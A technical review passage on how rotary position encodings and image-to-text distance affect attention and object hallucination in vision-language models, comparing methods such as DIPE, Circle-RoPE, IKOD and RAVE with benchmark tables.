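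The encoder column slightly overstates the effect, because the answer to a two-way question can also flip when the edit simply disrupts the model. Shifting the encoder's columns by half the width, which does not mirror them, changed about 80% of the answers.

A decoder can apparently use its indices, though, when the patches don't carry their own location. When Cui and colleagues removed the width information from InternVL3's encoder, accuracy on left-right questions fell to about chance. Mirroring the decoder's indices now changed the answers to 20.5% of the 44 questions that the model still answered consistently.

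### Do patches need different distances from the text?

Left-right questions test only direction, but position indices could still affect how well a model perceives each patch. *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL by making all patches of an image equally distant from the text.

A single set of indices cannot give every patch the same rotation relative to a text token without erasing the layout, because the patches would then have no rotation relative to each other. Liu and colleagues therefore used two sets. When text attended to the image, every patch had the same three indices, and when patches attended to one another, they kept their own rows and columns. They also tested the reverse, in which text attended to patches at their usual positions but patches attended to one another without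 position information. The results below are for the released Qwen3-VL-8B without retraining. The last column is the percentage of described objects that the model located with a box overlapping the correct box by at least half.

| Positions in Qwen3-VL-8B | 10 general benchmarks | 4 spatial benchmarks | Locating objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78.4 | 49.7 | 86.1 |
| All patches equally far from the text | 78.1 | 50.1 | 86.1 |
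| No positions between patches | 74.1 | 48.6 | 5.3 |

Giving all image patches the same distance from the text made no practical difference, and the models with two and four billion parameters gave the same result. The shared indices were the top-left patch's usual ones, so on each axis every other patch either moved farther from the text or stayed where it was. If distance within the picture put patches at a real disadvantage in Qwen3-VL, moving nearly all of them to the far corner should have worsened the results. But the greatest extra distance in a typical image is only a few dozen steps, so the test does not rule out an effect over hundreds of steps.

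Removing the positions between patches severely impaired the released model's ability to locate objects, mainly because the model had learned to depend on them. Liu and colleagues trained new models under each arrangement, starting from a text decoder and using three random seeds. Without positions between patches, the four-billion-parameter model located 85.9% of the objects, compared with 86.4% for the usual arrangement. The gap widened when the test required a more exact box. The score fell from 74.2% to 72.4% at an overlap of 70%, and from 28.0% to 23.9% at 90%. Equal distances from the text raised the score at 90% overlap to 29.2%.

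This suggests a limit to how far designers should share position indices. A model can work without separate distances from text to each patch, and may even perform slightly better. But it benefits from information about where patches are relative to one another when a task requires precision, and POPE doesn't require it.

### What to do with the gaps after pruning

Pruning also requires a choice about position steps. If a method keeps 64 of the 576 image tokens and discards the rest before they reach the decoder, the remaining tokens can keep their old indices, with gaps between them, or be renumbered 1 to 64. FastV and VisPruner renumber the tokens, while VisionZip, DivPrune and HoloV keep the old indices.

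In *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference* (June 2026), Cho, Baek and colleagues compared closing the gaps that removed image tokens leave in the position indices with keeping the old indices. They used HoloV to cut LLaVA-1.5's image to 64 tokens on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and measured the share of attention on the image in each layer. The share was lower than with the full image when the gaps were closed, and substantially lower still when the old indices were kept. This held whether the attending token was text or another image token.

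This is some of the most direct evidence that distance lowers attention to an image in LLaVA-1.5. Both versions have the same kept patches and text, so neither the picture's content nor the number of competing tokens can explain the difference. Closing the gaps moves a token in the top-left corner from 576 steps before the question to 64, which raises the aligned curve with a base of 10,000 from 0.25 to 0.49. However, it changes the distances between patches as well as their distances to the text, and both changes carry over from layer to layer. The comparison also concerns only the fixed distance to the prompt, in a decoder with a small base, and it measures attention rather than errors.

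Closing the gaps between position indices discards the image's layout, so more attention to the image is not always better. Patches from opposite ends of the picture can end up with adjacent indices, and a model that has learned what a distance of 24 means will misread them. Cui and colleagues cite a pruning study, *IVC-Prune*, in which merging tokens and reassigning their indices made models worse at locating objects. For this reason, Cho and colleagues keep the old indices and raise the attention weights of distant patches separately.

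## Holding the distance between text and image constant

Ring numbering and multi-axis RoPE bring the image closer to the question, but its distance from the text being generated still grows by one position with each new answer token. Circle-RoPE places every patch equally far from a given text token, but that shared distance also grows as the answer gets longer. DIPE prevents this growth by keeping each patch at the same distance from every answer token. The growth is supposed to explain why attention to the image fades during a long caption.

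### A ring around the text axis

The three indices that multi-axis RoPE gives each token can serve as coordinates in space. A text token's indices are all equal, so text runs along a straight diagonal line. The patches of an image form a flat grid, and some are closer to the text than others. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Circle-RoPE*, bend this grid into a ring around the line, like a wheel around an axle. The ring has a radius of 10 and is perpendicular to the line. A text token that is $n$ steps from the ring's centre on each axis therefore has the same straight-line distance to every patch:

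$$\sqrt{3n^2 + 10^2}$$

A patch's place on the ring is the average of its direction from the centre of the image and its position in raster order, with the raster positions scaled to angles so that the whole image makes one full turn. With direction alone, patches on the same ray from the centre would sit at almost the same point on the ring.

The common distance still grows as the answer gets longer, from 36 for a text token with $n = 20$ to 899 for one with $n = 519$.

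RoPE, however, rotates each pair of dimensions by the distance along a single axis, so equal straight-line distances don't guarantee equal rotations, as Liu and colleagues point out. For example, two patches on opposite sides of the ring, at (−7.1, 7.1, 0) and (7.1, −7.1, 0), are both 173.5 away from a text token at (100, 100, 100). But their distances from it along the first axis are 107.1 and 92.9, so for a pair that turns by one radian per step, the two rotations differ by more than two full circles. Wang and colleagues' proof that the ring removes positional preference assumes that the score depends only on straight-line distance. That is a reasonable approximation for very slow pairs, which hardly turn over 14 steps, but not for fast ones.

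Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a million examples, alternating the ring with the ordinary grid from layer to layer. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 57.46 to 58.46, and more than half the gain came from AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams. Using the ring in every layer, or in only the upper or lower half of the network, gave almost the same average.

They also tested a single shared index for all patches, which lowered the average from 56.76 to 54.67, while the ring raised it to 57.76. They conclude that equal distances help only if the image keeps its layout. This comparison needs some caution because its scores for both the ordinary grid and the ring are lower than in the main results by exactly 1, 0.5, 1, 1 and 0 points on the five benchmarks, which is unlikely for separate test runs.

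Liu and colleagues' two sets of indices are a better test of whether patches should be equally far from the text. Precise object location improved more with two other numbering schemes, VideoRoPE and HoPE, where the share of boxes that overlapped the correct one by at least 90% rose by 1.4 to 9.1 points, though with only one training run each. Neither group tested hallucination in long captions.

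### Two copies of every query

In March 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed a way to keep the image at a fixed distance while the text grows. They call it inter-modal Distance Invariant Position Encoding (DIPE). It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into segments of text and image. A question and its answer belong to the same segment, because no image comes between them.
2. Give each token its usual position index and an anchor, which is the usual index of the first token in its segment.
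3. Make two copies of each query, and rotate one by the usual index and the other by the anchor. Rotate each key once, by its usual index.
4. Use the first copy to attend to tokens of the same kind (text to text, or image to image) and the anchored copy to attend to tokens of the other kind.
5. Merge the two results.

The merge uses the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated scores, called log-sum-exp. Let $\ell_1$ be this quantity for tokens of the same kind and $\ell_2$ for tokens of the other kind, and let $O_1$ and $O_2$ be the two attention outputs. The combined output is

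$$O = \frac{e^{\ell_1}O_1 + e^{\ell_2}O_2}{e^{\ell_1}+e^{\ell_2}}$$

For a text query, $e^{\ell_1}$ is the total mass of the text tokens and $e^{\ell_2}$ is the total mass of the image tokens. The formula therefore gives exactly the same result as a single softmax over all the tokens, and the same total attention is still divided between image and text. The stored keys and values don't change. In Chen and colleagues' timing test with an 8K-token input, generating one token took 20.1 milliseconds instead of 18.1.

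The table shows the distances for a 24-by-24 image at the start of the input, followed by a 20-token question. For multi-axis RoPE, the three numbers are the distances in time, height and width.

| Encoding and patch | Answer token 1 | Answer token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE, top-left | 596 | 1,095 |
| Plain RoPE with DIPE, top-left | 576 | 576 |
| Plain RoPE, bottom-right | 21 | 520 |
| Plain RoPE with DIPE, bottom-right | 1 | 1 |
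| Multi-axis, top-left | 44, 44, 44 | 543, 543, 543 |
| Multi-axis with DIPE, top-left | 24, 24, 24 | 24, 24, 24 |
| Multi-axis, bottom-right | 44, 21, 21 | 543, 520, 520 |
| Multi-axis with DIPE, bottom-right | 24, 1, 1 | 24, 1, 1 |

With plain RoPE, DIPE also preserves the bottom-right corner's advantage throughout the answer. On the aligned curve with a base of one million, that corner keeps 98% of its score, while the top-left corner keeps 50%. Without DIPE, the two are nearly equal by answer token 500, with the bottom-right corner at 51% and the top-left at 45%. Multi-axis RoPE avoids most of this problem because its patches are at most 24 steps from the anchor.

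The distance is constant only within a text segment. If a second image appears later in the conversation, the text after it gets a new anchor and is farther from the first image.

### Eight thousand tokens of irrelevant text

Chen and colleagues trained models with and without DIPE on the same data. Each model combined the language model Qwen2.5-3B with a SigLIP2 vision encoder. They first trained only the projector on 558,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and the language model together on 779,000 instruction examples.

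They tested all the models on 19 benchmarks with greedy decoding. In the standard test, the question follows the image directly. In the long test, 8K tokens of irrelevant text come between them. (Interleaved multi-axis RoPE is the version that Qwen3-VL uses.)

| Encoding | 19 benchmarks, no added text | 19 benchmarks, 8K added | POPE, no added text | POPE, 8K added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RoPE | 51.45 | 46.31 | 85.52 | 78.49 |
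| Plain RoPE with DIPE | 51.60 | 48.31 | 85.70 | 81.37 |
| Multi-axis | 51.15 | 44.69 | 85.85 | 74.50 |
| Multi-axis with DIPE | 51.38 | 48.79 | 87.19 | 85.58 |
| Interleaved | 51.49 | 46.50 | 85.80 | 75.13 |
| Interleaved with DIPE | 51.41 | 48.51 | 86.08 | 83.72 |

DIPE barely changes the average when the question directly follows the image, but raises it by 2.0 to 4.1 points when the irrelevant text is present. With multi-axis RoPE, the added text lowers the average by 6.5 points without DIPE and by 2.6 points with it, so DIPE prevents about 60% of the drop. It prevents 42% with interleaved RoPE and 36% with plain RoPE. Much of the drop therefore remains even when the distance to the image is held constant.

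Of the three encodings, multi-axis RoPE scores lowest on the long test and gains the most from DIPE. Chen and colleagues attribute its low score to the uneven division of dimension pairs among the axes, which worsens the effect of distance. With DIPE, all three encodings score within half a point of one another.

POPE shows one of the largest gains. With multi-axis RoPE, the irrelevant text lowers the score by 11.4 points without DIPE and by 1.6 points with it. A single score for each model doesn't show whether DIPE keeps the model from inventing objects, overlooking real ones, or both.

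DIPE lowered some scores in the long test. With interleaved RoPE, the score fell by 3.15 points on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, and by about 0.3 points on two mathematics benchmarks. With multi-axis RoPE, it fell by 1.76 points on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics, and with plain RoPE, by 1.74 points on BLINK, a test of visual perception.

Differences of this size on one benchmark mean little. DIPE hardly changes the distances when no text is added, yet it still raised the multi-axis model's RealWorldQA score by 3.5 points and lowered its V* score by 2.6, probably because of chance in training. The averages are much steadier, and the gains also appear with other language models. With multi-axis RoPE in the long test, DIPE raised the average from 40.21 to 44.46 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 29.51 to 38.32 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The smallest model's score on the counting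 test CountBench rose from 30.35 to 63.95.

Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the irrelevant text from 0 to 32K tokens on nine benchmarks. Accuracy fell steadily with ordinary multi-axis RoPE but much less with DIPE, so the gap widened. DIPE also scored higher on a separate test of reasoning about images in long documents, but both models' scores dropped sharply at 64K tokens.

### Same text, different indices

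In Chen and colleagues' long test, both models receive the same image, irrelevant text and question. Softmax dilution therefore involves the same number of tokens in both, and the only designed difference is in the position indices between text and image. DIPE improves accuracy with every encoding and every language model, which it should not do if dilution explained the whole loss. This is good evidence that position has a causal effect on accuracy in these models.

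The attention measurements support the same conclusion. With 8K tokens of irrelevant text, the image's share of attention was very low in the early layers of the ordinary multi-axis model. DIPE raised that share throughout the network and recovered much of the loss in the early layers. Xing and colleagues also found a direct effect of rotation in the first layer of LLaVA-1.5.

Even with DIPE, the image's share of attention falls as the irrelevant text grows from 0K to 32K. Chen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, which the merge formula does not remove. In the earlier worked example, removing the RoPE penalty would raise the image's final share only from 0.11 to 0.14.

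The comparison is still limited because the two models learned different weights. It measures the effect of training and running a model with DIPE, not the effect of changing the indices in a model that has already been trained.

### Moving the image in a finished model

In *Keep Images in Sight* (November 2026), Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of position without retraining. They gave four released models an image and a question with no added text, and changed only the positions. In one version, they raised the question's position indices, which moved the question away from everything before it. In the other, they rotated the stored image keys backwards, which moved only the image.

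On TextVQA, a shift of 24K positions lowered all four models' scores, whether the question or only the image moved. A LLaVA model built on Llama 3.1 lost about six points either way, while InternVL3-2B lost 8.5 points when the question moved and 3.7 when only the image moved. On POPE, a shift of 8K lowered InternVL3-2B's score by 11.2 points when the question moved but by 0.4 when only the image moved. Most of the 11.2-point loss apparently came from separating the question from the text before it, such as the system prompt. A test that moves the question can therefore overstate the effect of the image's distance.

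A reverse experiment placed 32K tokens of essays between the image and the question, then rotated the image keys forward until the question was at its normal distance from the image. The weights and the text stayed the same. Scores improved in 97 of 100 combinations of ten models and ten benchmarks. The Llama 3.1 model's TextVQA score rose from 29.8 to 55.4. On a sample of 100 questions, the image's share of that model's attention rose from 3.55% to 12.05%.

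Restoring the distance in a long input thus helped far more than adding distance in a short one hurt. Softmax may explain part of this asymmetry. If image and text start with equal mass and extra distance halves the image's mass, the image's share drops from 50% to 33%, a loss of one third. If the text starts with ten times the image's mass, the same halving cuts the image's share from 9.1% to 4.8%, a loss of nearly half. A RoPE penalty therefore reduces the image's share by a larger proportion when there is more competing text.

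Position did not account for the whole loss. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 79.6 on TextVQA with no added text, 37.6 with 32K tokens of added text, and 71.6 with the same amount of text after the correction. Even with the correction, all six models in that comparison scored lower than they had on the short input.

### From inserted text to long captions

Irrelevant text is a poor substitute for a model's own description of an image, because the description carries visual information that later tokens can use. Inserted text can also hurt performance for reasons unrelated to distance. Inserting only 1K tokens of essays lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, from 76.6% to 26.6%, and restoring the image's distance lowered it slightly further.

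A caption of 500 tokens is also much shorter than the inserted passages, but the score does not fall in proportion to length. In the earlier multi-axis example, 499 answer tokens lowered the top-left patch's aligned score from 0.68 to 0.50. Inserting 8,192 tokens instead would lower it to 0.31. If logarithmic decay caused the losses in Chen and colleagues' test, a long caption should lower the score nearly half as much as the inserted passages.

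Chen and colleagues didn't test this directly. They didn't evaluate on CHAIR, and a POPE answer needs only one word. In answers that short, DIPE helps by skipping over the inserted text, and keeping the distance constant during generation makes little difference.

Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their method. The standard version corrects the image's position once, before the question, and the distance then grows as usual during the answer. The second version updates the position at every answer token, which keeps the distance constant. The table shows the scores with 32K tokens of added text.

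| Model | TextVQA, growing | TextVQA, constant | MathVista, growing | MathVista, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.2 | 61.8 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 60.2 |
| InternVL3-2B | 53.2 | 54.3 | 44.6 | 46.6 |
| LLaVA-Llama3.1-8B | 55.4 | 54.2 | 26.8 | 27.0 |

Keeping the distance constant during the answer gave no consistent benefit. TextVQA answers are usually only a few words long, which leaves little room for a benefit. MathVista is a better test because models often reason at length, but with 500 questions per score, differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Neither benchmark requires the model to keep finding new objects, as a detailed caption does. The missing experiment would compare the CHAIR scores and recall of 512-token captions generated with and without DIPE.

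### Far away or merely unfamiliar

A model might make poor use of an image 8,000 steps away because RoPE lowers the image's attention scores at that distance, or because few training examples placed an image so far from the question. DIPE would help in both cases, since it keeps the image at distances the model was trained on.

This objection is serious because the appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper gives a maximum training length of 8,192 tokens for both stages. An image and a question with 8K tokens of irrelevant text exceed that limit, and the tests with 16K and 32K tokens go far beyond it. Even within the limit, long distances would have been rare. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024) shows that training data contain fewer pairs of tokens at longer distances. A full sequence of 8,192 tokens has 8,191 pairs at distance 1 but only 192 at distance 8,000.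 The language model had probably seen longer texts before, but without images.

Unfamiliar distances could cause trouble with RoPE because, beyond the training length, slow dimension pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists this as a separate cause of failure from softmax dilution. With a base of one million, 30 of 64 pairs don't complete a full rotation within 8,192 positions. These slow pairs also matter most for finding distant information in text. Decay and unfamiliarity may not be fully separate causes, because *Fourier Position Embedding* (2024) attributes RoPE's decay to pairs that never completed a full rotation in training.

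Research on text shows that an apparent effect of distance can have another cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) placed up to 30K tokens between some evidence and a question, and masked them so that the model could not attend to them. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9%. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) compared masked and visible filler at the same distance. At 32K tokens, accuracy was between 96% and 99% with three kinds of visible filler and between 48% and 54% when the same filler was masked, so distance itself did not cause the drop. The paper attributes it to the long empty gap, which a model never encounters in training. Visible filler can also lower accuracy, though. On a general knowledge test, 4,096 tokens of whitespace reduced a small model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%.

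Xu and colleagues' tests on short inputs create the same kind of empty gap, so they may exaggerate the harm from distance. The researchers acknowledge that these tests can't separate the effects of particular rotation speeds from those of positions that were rare in training. Chen and colleagues' long test avoids the gap because the inserted text is visible, but the distance from the question to the image is still unusual relative to the model's training.

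The benefit in Xu and colleagues' main experiment also varies with training length. The figures below show the average points gained by restoring the image's distance after 32K tokens of added text.

| Model family | Longest training input | Gain on POPE | Gain on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4 models) | 262,144 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (2 models) | 32,768 | 14.7 | 26.2 |
| InternVL3 (2 models) | About 32,000 | 9.0 | 16.1 |
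| LLaVA-OneVision (1 model) | 32,768 | 19.4 | 6.6 |

The Qwen3-VL models, which were trained on much longer inputs, gain the least on both benchmarks. One would expect this if training on long inputs makes a model less sensitive to distance. But these models also differ from the others in training data and position encoding, so the pattern is only suggestive.

Further evidence comes from giving the image higher position indices than the question. When queries and keys are perfectly aligned, only the size of the distance matters, because the cosine is the same for positive and negative angles. But average POPE accuracy over six models was 68.9% with the image about 16K positions before the question and 54.5% with it about 16K positions after. The aligned decay curve can't explain that difference, but unfamiliarity can, because the causal mask never lets a question attend to an image that comes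 later. Offsets between trained queries and keys could also contribute. InternVL3-2B scored 16%, far below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were no longer a usable yes or no.

Ge and colleagues' work on fractional steps provides the best evidence that training can overcome a large distance. After long-input training, their model found images about as well in inputs of 64,000 tokens as in inputs of 1,000, even with whole position steps, so RoPE had not made an image unusable at that range. Chen and colleagues' experiment could be repeated after training both models with long passages between image and question. This would show how much of DIPE's advantage comes from avoiding unfamiliar distances.

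## Correcting attention scores or adding a separate path to the image

Other remedies leave the image's position indices unchanged and instead adjust attention scores, reduce the text that competes with the image, or give the decoder a second way to read the image. If a model then invents fewer objects while the image stays just as far away, this suggests that RoPE decay doesn't cause all of its errors. But a remedy can also compensate for the decay without removing it.

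### A bonus for matching tokens

Gao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Me*, change the attention scores of a finished model in three steps, without training:

1. Take the cosine of the angle between query and key, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and add it to the score. This should help distant tokens whose content matches.
2. Multiply the score by a bell-shaped curve that falls with distance. This should protect the local structure that the first step disturbs.
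3. Multiply the score by another curve that falls more slowly at long range. This should restore distant matches that are still too weak.

The method then combines the results before the softmax.

The bonus in the first step fits the aim best because its formula uses the query and key without rotation, so the bonus does not shrink with distance. The effect is modest. Raising the cosine from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score, which multiplies the token's weight by about 1.3. The bonus also applies to every pair of tokens, near or far, text or image, so an improvement could come from sharper matching in general.

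The second step adds a distance penalty to a method meant to counteract one. For a pair at distance $d$, the multiplier is

$$w^{\,(d/(s\,d_{\max}))^2}$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the greatest distance in the input, $w$ is a chosen minimum, and $s$ is the pair's similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao and colleagues say that high similarity softens the penalty. But $s$ never exceeds 1, so dividing by it can only make the distance longer. If $w$ were 0.5, the farthest token would keep half its score at $s=1$ and only 6% at $s=0.5$. In the third step, the printed formula gives the farthest tokens the same multiplier whatever their similarity, although distant matches are what this step is supposed to rescue.

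Multiplying scores also has opposite effects on positive and negative ones. A factor of 0.5 lowers a score of 4 to 2, but raises a score of −4 to −2, which gives that token more weight. Leng and colleagues mention this problem with a multiplicative version of their own method. (Gao and colleagues' notation is ambiguous here, because their formula for the score already includes the softmax.)

Gao and colleagues report consistent improvements on visual question answering. Answers on these tests are usually short, so the results provide little evidence about attention that fades over a long caption.

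### Faster rotation in diffusion models

A diffusion vision-language model starts with an answer made entirely of identical placeholders called mask tokens. At each step, it predicts all the missing words at once and keeps some of them. Attention runs in both directions, so an answer token can attend to placeholders on either side. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* found that the placeholders, which carry no content, together received about as much attention as the image, and attributed this to RoPE's bias toward nearby tokens.

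The proposed remedy, Monotonic RoPE Scaling, multiplies the rotation angle of each dimension pair by

$$s_i = 1 + \frac{\beta}{1+e^{-\eta(\tau_i-\tau_0)}}$$

Here $\tau_i$ runs from 0 for the fastest pair to 1 for the slowest. With the settings for the model LLaDA-V ($\eta=8$, $\tau_0=0.6$), the fastest pairs hardly change, and the slowest pair rotates faster by a fraction of almost $\beta$. The main text gives $\beta$ as 0.01, but the tables of settings give 0.1 for the same results.

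This is the opposite of the change one would make based on the aligned decay curve. The paper describes the slow components as amplified, but the change only speeds up their rotation and leaves the lengths of the arrows the same. For an aligned pair that turns by 0.001 radian per step, a $\beta$ of 0.1 lowers the cosine at distance 576 from 0.84 to 0.81. The paper still measured more attention to distant image tokens after the change. That is possible if the trained queries and keys are not aligned, because a faster turn can then bring some arrows closer together.

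The full method also includes mask prior suppression, which reduces the model's tendency to repeat filler words and is unrelated to position. The paper tested the two parts separately on LLaDA-V and another diffusion model, LaViDa. In the table, RefCOCOg scores descriptions of a marked region, and Ferret tests how well a model refers to and locates parts of an image. NTK and YaRN are standard methods that extend a model's context by making the slowly rotating pairs rotate even more slowly. DPad drops some of the placeholders and leaves the rotation unchanged.

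| Change | RefCOCOg, LLaDA-V | Ferret, LLaDA-V | RefCOCOg, LaViDa | Ferret, LaViDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 60.4 | 36.9 | 25.9 |
| Monotonic scaling only | 64.8 | 60.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 |
| Mask prior suppression only | 64.8 | 60.2 | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Both | 65.0 | 62.9 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| NTK | 61.9 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 30.9 |
| YaRN | 59.3 | 56.0 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| DPad | 64.7 | 60.3 | 39.6 | 30.8 |

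In LaViDa, speeding up the rotation of the slow pairs, slowing it down and dropping placeholders all gave nearly the same improvement. The direction of the rotation change is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, and the unmodified run may have been poor. In LLaDA-V, scaling alone changed these two scores by at most 0.2 points, but it raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of long answers, from 61.3 to 63.9. However, LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, and in the full method, doubling $\beta$ lowered the score to 59.8 while tripling it gave 63.9.

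The paper reports hallucination results only for both parts together, so they can't be attributed to the change in rotation alone. In LLaDA-V, CHAIR-S fell from 29.4 to 27.0, a difference of 12 captions out of 500, and CHAIR-I fell from 9.5 to 8.3. On AMBER, a set of 1,004 images with detailed annotations, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 41.1% to 40.6%, and the descriptions covered as many real objects as before.

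### Merging the text that competes with the image

Yang and colleagues attack softmax dilution instead. Their method, IKOD, makes two predictions for each new word. The first uses the stored keys and values as usual. For the second, IKOD shortens the text after the image:

1. In each layer, find the 40% of text tokens that paid the least attention to the image when the model processed them.
2. Assign every other text token to the nearest of these.
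3. Replace each group with one averaged key and one averaged value.

IKOD leaves the image entries unchanged. It then multiplies the second set of word scores by a weight and adds them to the first. It considers only words that are at least a tenth as probable as the most likely word in the ordinary prediction.

For a fixed query, averaging text keys always raises the image's share of attention. Suppose two text tokens have scores of 0 and 2. Their masses, the exponentials of the scores, are 1 and 7.4, for a total of 8.4. The dot product is linear, so the averaged key has the average score, 1, and a mass of 2.7. Because the exponential curves upwards, the merged mass is never more than the average of the two original masses, which is half their sum. The image's mass doesn't change, so its share rises. In the earlier example, where dilution alone had reduced the share to 0.14, merging equally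 scored text to 40% of its length would raise it to 0.29.

In a real decoder, merging in one layer changes the queries in the next, so the query isn't fixed. The image share still rose at 97.6% of steps in the second half of captions, from 13.8% to 21.5% on average.

Across all eight models, CHAIR-S fell from 36.9 to 32.4 and CHAIR-I from 10.1 to 8.0. Recall of real objects fell by one point, and captions became longer. The baselines use greedy decoding, which avoids the problem that inflated the POPE results for ring numbering.

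### Fewer errors at the same distance

In LLaVA, InternVL3 and InstructBLIP, IKOD's merging both reduces dilution and brings the query closer to the image. After 520 text tokens, merging leaves 208 entries, so the query moves 312 steps closer. The most recent text keys keep their old position indices, so they now come after the query, which never happens in training. On the aligned curve with a base of 10,000 and an unrotated score of 4, the move would multiply the mass of LLaVA-1.5's patches by 1.2 to 1.5. Merging equally scored text divides the text's mass by 2.5, so reduced dilution would still account for most of the change.

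The Qwen models, where the query stays in place, are a cleaner test. These averages, calculated from the published scores, show each group with ordinary greedy decoding and then with IKOD:

| Measure | Three Qwen models (same distance) | Five other models (shorter distance) |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-S | 34.2 → 32.3 | 38.4 → 32.4 |
| CHAIR-I | 8.4 → 6.5 | 11.1 → 8.8 |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 40.5% → 41.0% | 52.1% → 41.9% |
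| POPE F1 | 87.4 → 87.8 | 86.7 → 88.1 |

CHAIR-I fell by about a fifth in both groups, so hallucination can fall without any change in distance. But the evidence is uneven, because most of the reduction in the Qwen group came from Qwen2-VL, whose score fell from 7.4 to 4.0, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell only from 6.8 to 6.4. On AMBER, Qwen2-VL improved slightly, from 41.0% to 39.8%, but the other two Qwen models each got worse by more than a percentage point.

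The AMBER gain in the other group could reflect the shorter distance, but the models differ in many other ways. Over half of the gain comes from LLaVA-OneVision, where the share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 69.1% to 41.2%. In that model's CHAIR captions, recall also fell from 65.7% to 59.7%, even though the captions were 50% longer.

The rise in image attention may not explain the drop in errors. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that built the groups around the text tokens that attended most to the image. At the steps where a model began to name a hallucinated object, this version raised the image's share of attention by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for the standard version, but its CHAIR-I was 8.4, close to the standard version's 8.0. It therefore achieved four-fifths of the standard version's reduction in hallucination with less than half the gain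 in attention.

Averaging also blurs the text. A model that has just written "plate" may add "fork" because the two words often appear together, and blurring the model's earlier words could make this less likely. Merging only the words after the image in the prompt left CHAIR-I at 10.3, while merging only the generated answer lowered it to 7.9. Both explanations predict this result. A useful control would blur the text by the same amount, then lower the image's attention scores until the image's share of attention returned to its original level.

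The timing doesn't suggest a remedy that works mainly late in the caption either. With a limit of 128 tokens, CHAIR-S fell from 30.4 to 26.6. As with CCA, most of the gain comes early: about 3.8 of the 4.5 points gained at the full length come from the first 128 tokens. (Many captions end around that point, which leaves less room for a late effect.)

The POPE gains are less convincing as evidence of reduced hallucination, because the models mostly answered yes more often. Yang and colleagues publish accuracy and recall for runs with random sampling. In one common setup, IKOD raised recall from 80.4% to 84.9%, but the rate of yes answers for absent objects also rose, from 7.5% to 10.1%. The model's d′, a measure of how well it tells present objects from absent ones, was 2.30 without IKOD and 2.31 with it.

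IKOD also lowered the average score on MMBench, a general test, from 68.9 to 64.8. An adaptive version, IKOD-A, gives the merged prediction more weight when attention to the image has fallen. It scored 67.1 on MMBench and kept recall at the original level, but lowered CHAIR-I only to 9.2.

### A softmax for the image alone

In Persistent Visual Memory, Huang and colleagues let the decoder read the image through a path that text can't dilute. They add the path beside the feed-forward network, the part of each decoder layer that processes every token separately after attention. The text token's current vector $x$ goes through both:

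$$y = x + \mathrm{FFN}(x) + \lambda h$$

To compute $h$, the new module first shrinks $x$ and the image vectors. It then uses $x$ as a query over the image tokens alone, passes the result through a small network, and expands it to the original size. The gate $\lambda$ is a learned number that starts at zero, so the module has no effect before training. The original feed-forward network stays frozen, and image tokens skip the new path.

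As in CoMemo's memory path, the attention weights on the image always add up to one. Huang and colleagues prove that for a fixed $x$, the module's output doesn't depend on the length of the text. But $x$ comes from the ordinary attention step, where the text does dilute attention to the image, so the module may still receive a query that the image has influenced less.

The module raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 4.4 points in Qwen3-VL-4B and 4.8 points in the 8B model. The benchmarks cover general understanding and scientific reasoning, so the averages don't measure whether the models invent fewer objects in captions. Huang and colleagues report that the module helps more in longer answers, as one would expect if it counteracts fading attention.

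These gains don't show which cause of fading matters, distance or dilution, because the new path removes both. Its formula has no rotation, so distance doesn't affect its scores, and its softmax includes no text tokens to dilute attention to the image. CoMemo's memory path keeps RoPE, so it is a slightly better test of dilution. Huang and colleagues could separate the causes by training a second version with the usual rotation between text and image. If it gained as much as the original, distance would matter little in this module.

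### A learned adjustment for image scores

RAVE, from Leng and colleagues, keeps the image and text in one softmax but adds a learned number to each image token's score:

$$G_{ij} = \tanh\big((\bar q_i\cdot w_q)(\bar k_j\cdot w_k)\big)$$

Here $\bar q_i$ and $\bar k_j$ are the query and key before rotation, and $w_q$ and $w_k$ are short lists of weights learned for each layer. Because the vectors are unrotated, the adjustment doesn't shrink with distance. In the main version, RAVE applies the adjustment to a quarter of the heads, both while the model reads the question and while it answers.

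The tanh function keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1, so it can multiply a patch's mass by at most 2.7. The adjustment also depends on only one number from the query and one from the key, so it ranks the patches in the same order, or exactly the reverse, for every query in a head. It can favour generally informative patches over blank background, but it can't tailor the order to whether a query is about a dog or a car.

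RAVE doesn't stop dilution either. If every image token in the earlier worked example received the maximum bonus, the image's share would start at 0.73 instead of 0.50 but still fall to 0.31 after 512 tokens.

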